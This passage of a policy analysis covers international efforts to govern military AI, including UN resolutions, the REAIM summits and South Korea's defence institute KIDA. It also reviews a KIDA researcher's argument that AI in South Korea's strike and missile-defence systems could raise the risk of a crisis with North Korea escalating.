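The United States and Israel had switched their votes from yes to no within a year. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the Trump administration promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and warned that the resolution could lead to centralised control over a critical technology and over American troops. The administration also said it would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The resolution only convened a three-day informal meeting, so the objection is to what such meetings might lead to. The administration added that it welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI outside the UN.

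On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although fifteen months earlier all three had endorsed the Blueprint, which included a paragraph on human control over nuclear decisions. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, but their votes show that an endorsement reveals little about what a state will accept elsewhere. China did not vote against the resolution, although reporters had linked its refusal in Seoul to nuclear weapons.

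### A Coruña, 2026

Spain had planned to host the third REAIM summit in September 2025 but held it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Delegations from 85 governments attended. The outcome text, *Pathways to Action*, attracted less support than either of its predecessors. The official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names, 16 fewer than the Blueprint's total. China, India and Israel are again missing, and so is the United States.

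The American absence matters because the United States had said three months earlier that it welcomed engagement outside the UN, yet it did not endorse the A Coruña text. It has also suspended work on its own Political Declaration, according to Just Security. Its reluctance therefore seems to extend beyond the UN, although Just Security judges that Washington has not rejected REAIM the way it has rejected a UN role.

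The rest of the decline is harder to explain. The Korea Herald named nine of the states that endorsed the Blueprint, including Japan, France, Pakistan and Ukraine, and all except the United States are also on the Spanish list. Most of the countries that dropped out are probably less prominent, and they may have had ordinary reasons, such as a slow approval process at home.

| Text | States in support | China | India | Israel | Russia | United States |
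|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | 57 | endorsed | did not endorse | did not endorse | no invitation | endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | did not endorse | did not endorse | did not endorse | no invitation | endorsed |
| UN resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 | for | for | for | against | for |
| UN resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 | for | for | against | against | against |
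| *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | 45 | did not endorse | did not endorse | did not endorse | no invitation | did not endorse |

Nearly three times as many states supported the UN resolutions as endorsed the Blueprint, but the two counts measure different things. At the UN, a government with doubts can vote no, abstain or stay away, and the record distinguishes no votes and abstentions from absences. It can also vote for a text while abstaining on particular paragraphs, as India did. At a summit, a government can only endorse the whole text or not, and a missing name may mean opposition, indifference or the lack of a national policy.

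An endorsement of the Blueprint is still better evidence of a government's position than a vote for resolution 79/239, because the Blueprint is far more detailed. But that evidence goes out of date quickly. The 61 endorsers include the United States, which endorsed it under President Biden, and the Trump administration has endorsed nothing comparable.

### REAIM or the UN

The meeting that resolution 80/58 had called for took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Most states there wanted a new UN process open to every member, and many favoured an open-ended working group, the usual UN format for such discussions. Several wanted it to focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. China supported a new process and criticised the United States, which had decided not to attend, for weak oversight of its AI companies.

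Civil society groups asked for much more. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) called for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision-support systems, until states have agreed rules and effective safeguards. A commander would have to stop using a program that ranks buildings, for example. The group also insisted that human rights law applies in war as well as peace, a position India rejects. A working group would have to address that dispute early if it wanted to say anything specific about law.

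Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum instead. The Commission includes every member state but works by consensus, so any government could block a recommendation. It was also an awkward choice for 2026 because US objections to an agenda item on emerging technologies had already prevented it from holding a formal session.

Just Security suggests that a consensus rule could make a working group more attractive to Russia and the United States, since each could block an outcome it opposed. That would bring in the states that matter most militarily, but they could greatly weaken any agreement. Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the outcome of the November 2026 autonomous-weapons talks, which used the same rule, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A working group that required consensus might struggle to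 agree on a text even as detailed as the Blueprint. A group that decided by majority, as the General Assembly does, could go further but might lose both powers.

Timing was also a problem, because many governments wanted to know the future of the weapons talks before committing to another process. The First Committee met in October, but the review conference did not meet until November. The weapons talks have since been extended to 2028, which removed the uncertainty, but a working group on military AI would now have to run alongside them, and small delegations would have to cover both.

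REAIM's advantage is that it can proceed without the reluctant states and can include companies. In Seoul, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted that some states would stay out, telling Reuters that "we will never have the whole world on board". But the UN has begun to compete with REAIM in involving companies. In June UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, and in October it announced a forum there for governments, companies and researchers working on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre has money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, which have both voted against UN resolutions on military AI. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

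Kenya used the Geneva meetings to announce a fourth REAIM summit, in Nairobi in April 2027, though some diplomats had expected A Coruña to be the last. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants the summit to focus on putting responsible AI into practice through capacity-building and stronger institutions. Kenya's Ministry of Defence was already preparing for it in October, according to its *Ministry of Defence steps up preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit*. For African governments with little military AI of their own, direct access to the companies that build it may be a better reason to attend than another text to endorse.

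## KIDA's part, and a KIDA researcher's later analysis

Kenya wants the Nairobi summit to put responsible AI into practice, which is largely a job for defence ministries. KIDA advises South Korea's defence ministry. The government founded the institute in 1979, according to On Think Tanks' *Korea Institute for Defense Analyses*, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists a separate law for it among the country's defence statutes. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* lists KIDA's official functions, which include research on security policy, military strategy, personnel, budgets and the choice of weapons. KIDA also gives technical advice on defence IT projects.

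This work can affect what the armed forces buy. When the government was considering a light aircraft carrier in 2021, KIDA was due to check the total cost before the budget proposal went to the National Assembly, according to Asia Business Daily's *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development*.

KIDA conducts more than 200 research projects a year and publishes summaries of selected ones in its KIDA Brief series. The summaries from 2023 include one on joint command and control and one on strengthening the three-axis system, South Korea's plan against North Korean missiles. KIDA has also published an English-language journal since 1989, and it issues a newsletter for foreign readers, including members and staff of the US Congress. Because much of KIDA's research is not public, the lack of a public paper on a subject is weak evidence that KIDA has not studied it.

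### KIDA and the summit

KIDA's only documented role in the Seoul summit was attending the preparatory meeting on 3 June 2024. Lee Won Ik, the ambassador in charge of the preparatory team, chaired the meeting and urged the ministries to cooperate closely, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). The ministry mentions no task for KIDA. There is no public evidence that the institute ran a session, supplied a speaker or presented a paper at the summit, or helped run the Seoul Defense Dialogue that followed on 11 and 12 September.

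The Seoul Defense Dialogue is the defence ministry's own forum. Its 2023 programme includes a session on the military use of AI, its control and ethical responsibilities. GC REAIM held a regional meeting and a symposium in Seoul on the same two days as the 2024 Dialogue. Its partner for both was the Seoul International Law Academy, according to HCSS's *Second GC REAIM Meeting Seoul, South Korea*.

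### KIDA's research on military AI

In 2023, the year of the first REAIM summit, KIDA's policy journal published J. Jae-Gyu's study of ethics for defence AI. It proposed five principles: human dignity, controllability, safety, responsibility and explicability. *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025), a conference paper on AI in fighter aircraft, summarises the study and says KIDA used the Analytic Hierarchy Process to rank such principles. In this method, people compare items two at a time. They might rate safety as three times as important as explicability. A calculation then converts the ratings into a set of weights.

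The conference paper fairly criticises the method for taking too little account of changing conditions in combat. The method would give controllability the same weight for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile as for the commander with a list of 60 buildings. The weights also reflect what the respondents consider important, which may not be what would prevent mistakes. KIDA's five principles overlap a good deal with the six in the Blueprint, but that does not show that the drafters used the study, because the US Defense Department already had a similar list.

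Other KIDA work concerns organisation. In August 2025 three researchers published a KIDA paper on adapting South Korea's command system to the American idea of linking land, sea, air, space and cyber forces in one network. 장 and 최 (2026) write in *AI 시대 미국 국방부 ‘최고 디지털 및 인공지능 사무소(CDAO)’의 등장과 역할 변화* that KIDA treated the Pentagon's central AI office as a key means of spreading data and AI through the armed forces. They complain that South Korean research on that office, including KIDA's, mostly presents it as a model to follow and looks only at particular programmes.

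KIDA also has a practical role in data. According to Bae (2024), in *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a Defense Data Analysis Center opened within KIDA in 2023. The Defense AI Center opened the following year under the Agency for Defense Development instead.

### What South Korea is building

In March 2026 the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group that works on reducing nuclear risks, published a policy brief by KIDA research fellow Suon Choi on the risks of South Korea's military AI. Choi has advised the defence ministry on innovation, but the views in the brief are Choi's, not KIDA's.

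Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, gives three reasons for the country's haste: North Korea's growing nuclear and missile forces, a shrinking population, and the planned transfer of wartime command from the United States to South Korea. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told a review meeting in November 2025 that falling troop numbers had made AI "no longer optional" (South Korean Ministry of National Defense, *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation*, 2025).

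Front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division already use AI to analyse surveillance footage, and AI replaces or assists human sentries along the Demilitarized Zone and the coast. The army has also upgraded its tactical command system to prepare for crewed and uncrewed units fighting together.

The more consequential project is probably the command system that South Korean and American forces share. It has been in operation since 2015, and an upgrade will add AI analysis of the battlefield and automated decision support. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company, won the upgrade contract, worth 93.7 billion won. South Korea hopes to take over wartime command in 2028 but expects the upgraded system to be operational only by 2029, so its generals may lead the combined forces before they have the new software.

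The government has promised more than 3 trillion won by 2027 for ten strategic defence technologies, only one of which is AI. The 2026 figure for AI-based command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving is 142.7 billion won. That is four times the previous year's amount, but only about 2.4 per cent of the year's defence research and development budget of 5.84 trillion won.

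The ministry also created a deputy minister's post and a planning bureau for AI in January 2026, because responsibility had been scattered among the ministry, the procurement agency, the armed services and research bodies. The government plans five secure sites where companies can develop AI with de-identified defence data. The ministry wants an "AI Staff Officer" by 2028 and has said that AI "combat staff" will assist commanders in the field. Choi discusses these reforms mostly in terms of speed and coordination, and writes little about how the ministry will test the systems.

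### Three routes to instability

Choi considers it too early to predict an era of offensive or defensive superiority, because software that finds targets and matches weapons to them can serve attackers or defenders. The dangers Choi identifies come from how commanders might act on the systems' output.

Imperfect predictions are one danger. If a program misclassifies a routine movement of North Korean missile launchers as preparation to fire, South Korea may respond to an attack that North Korea is not planning.

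AI can also shorten the time between a warning and a decision, so that fighting can start sooner and there is less opportunity to communicate with the other side. If software does 20 minutes of analysis in two, a commander could instead spend the other 18 checking the result or telephoning somebody. But one of South Korea's stated goals for AI is to shorten the time it takes to decide on a strike, which suggests that at least part of the time saved will go towards striking sooner.

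The last danger is that an enemy can disrupt the communications links and chips that AI systems depend on. The more a force relies on one hub, the more it loses when that hub fails. If North Korea jammed a relay station to hide a small drone incursion, and the same station fed the South's command system, commanders in Seoul would lose some of their information. They might reasonably conclude that a general attack had begun, and South Korea or the United States might respond much more forcefully than the incursion warranted. Any networked force has this problem, but AI makes it worse if commanders come to depend on a constant flow of data.

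### The nuclear argument

Choi's main concern is the three-axis system. The plans for AI in each part are as follows:

| Part | Purpose | Planned use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Chain | Strike missiles before launch | Identify and track targets, operate drones and robots, shorten the decision to strike |
| Korean Air and Missile Defense | Intercept missiles in flight | Predict trajectories, assign interceptors, combine sensor data, reduce false alarms |
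| Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation | Retaliate on a large scale | Support command decisions, manage target lists, assess damage |

Choi takes these plans from a 2022 article in the South Korean military's newspaper. They are goals, and do not show how well any of the software works. For the nuclear argument, though, what North Korea believes about the system matters as much as how well it works. Choi puts the argument in a single sentence. With the steps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

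1. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government only if enough of them would survive a first strike and get past the South's defences.
2. AI could help the South find the missiles, decide more quickly to attack them, and intercept those that it missed.
3. North Korean leaders might therefore come to believe that they would lose their weapons early in a war. They could be wrong, but they can't inspect the South's software, and the South wants its retaliation to look certain.
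4. In a crisis they would have little time to judge whether a strike was coming. If they waited, they might lose the arsenal, so they might use it first.

A feedback loop could also develop. Frightened leaders might move their missiles out of storage to protect them, and the Kill Chain's software might classify the move as preparation for an attack.

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not remove this danger. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and the AI in question belongs to its conventional missiles, sensors and command systems. Even if North Korea's leader decided personally on every launch, with no AI involved, the leader could still fear losing the arsenal and order an early launch. The Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons covers actions that inform a decision on nuclear use, but the South's targeting software informs a conventional strike. GC REAIM's proposed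 binding rule on who authorises nuclear use would not address the problem either. Such rules address a different danger, that a machine's error leads directly to a launch.

### Deterrence and false alarms

Better detection could also make war less likely. If North Korea expects the South to intercept its missiles and retaliate without fail, it has less reason to attack. This is the official rationale for the three-axis system, and it is persuasive for an attack that the North might plan in calm conditions, but less so for the crisis that worries Choi. Leaders who think a strike is already on its way expect to be destroyed whatever they do, so the threat of retaliation deters them less.

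AI might therefore reduce the risk of a planned attack and increase the risk of a panicked one. Choi calls AI a "double-edged sword" but does not estimate which effect is larger. The brief also cites no direct evidence of how North Korea's leaders view the South's AI, so the danger is plausible but its likelihood is unclear.

Choi also suggests that AI monitoring of the Demilitarized Zone could provide accurate data and prevent false alerts that might set off a retaliatory strike. But the risk also depends on how long officers have to check each alarm. In a hypothetical example, an older warning system produces two false alarms a year, and officers have an hour to check each one. They catch 99 in 100, so an average of 0.02 a year get through. A new AI system cuts false alarms to 0.2 a year but leaves officers only five minutes to check each one. They catch 80 in 100, so an average of 0.04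 a year get through, twice as many as before. If officers still had the full hour, the average would fall to 0.002.

Greater accuracy does not solve the nuclear problem and may make it worse. It would reduce dangerous errors in the Kill Chain, but it would also give North Korea more reason to fear for its arsenal. The case for AI is therefore strongest for border monitoring and weakest for strikes before launch. Interception falls in between because it doesn't threaten missiles on the ground but could stop the few that survived a first strike.

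### Choi's recommendations and North Korea

Choi's most practical recommendation is that South Korea and the United States agree on safeguards for AI in their Combined Forces Command, with shared protocols to avoid escalation. This needs only two governments, which already plan operations together. Choi does not specify the protocols, but a minimum time for checking an alarm before any strike would directly address the problem of speed. The delay would also carry a military risk, since a missile might launch while officers were still checking.

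Choi also wants crisis communications between Seoul, Washington and Pyongyang, "to whatever extent possible", and AI systems designed to calm a confrontation. Border monitoring, for example, could show without intrusive inspections whether both sides were keeping to an agreement. For that to work, North Korea would have to trust data from its enemy's sensors, knowing that a camera used to verify a withdrawal can also help to find targets.

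The last recommendation is to build on REAIM. Choi thinks South Korea could lead the design of AI safety rules with other countries, including North Korea, put indirect pressure on the North to follow basic safety norms, and raise the subject in future inter-Korean talks. The prospects look poor, because non-binding texts exert little pressure and North Korea voted against even the modest UN resolutions on military AI. It has even less reason to accept rules from a process that South Korea helped found.

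South Korea could announce, without North Korea's agreement, that no strike will rest on a software warning alone and that officers will always have a set time to check the warning. This would be a confidence-building measure of the kind the Blueprint encourages. North Korea might not believe the announcement, and South Korea's armed forces might not want the policy, because the Kill Chain is supposed to shorten the time it takes to decide on a strike.
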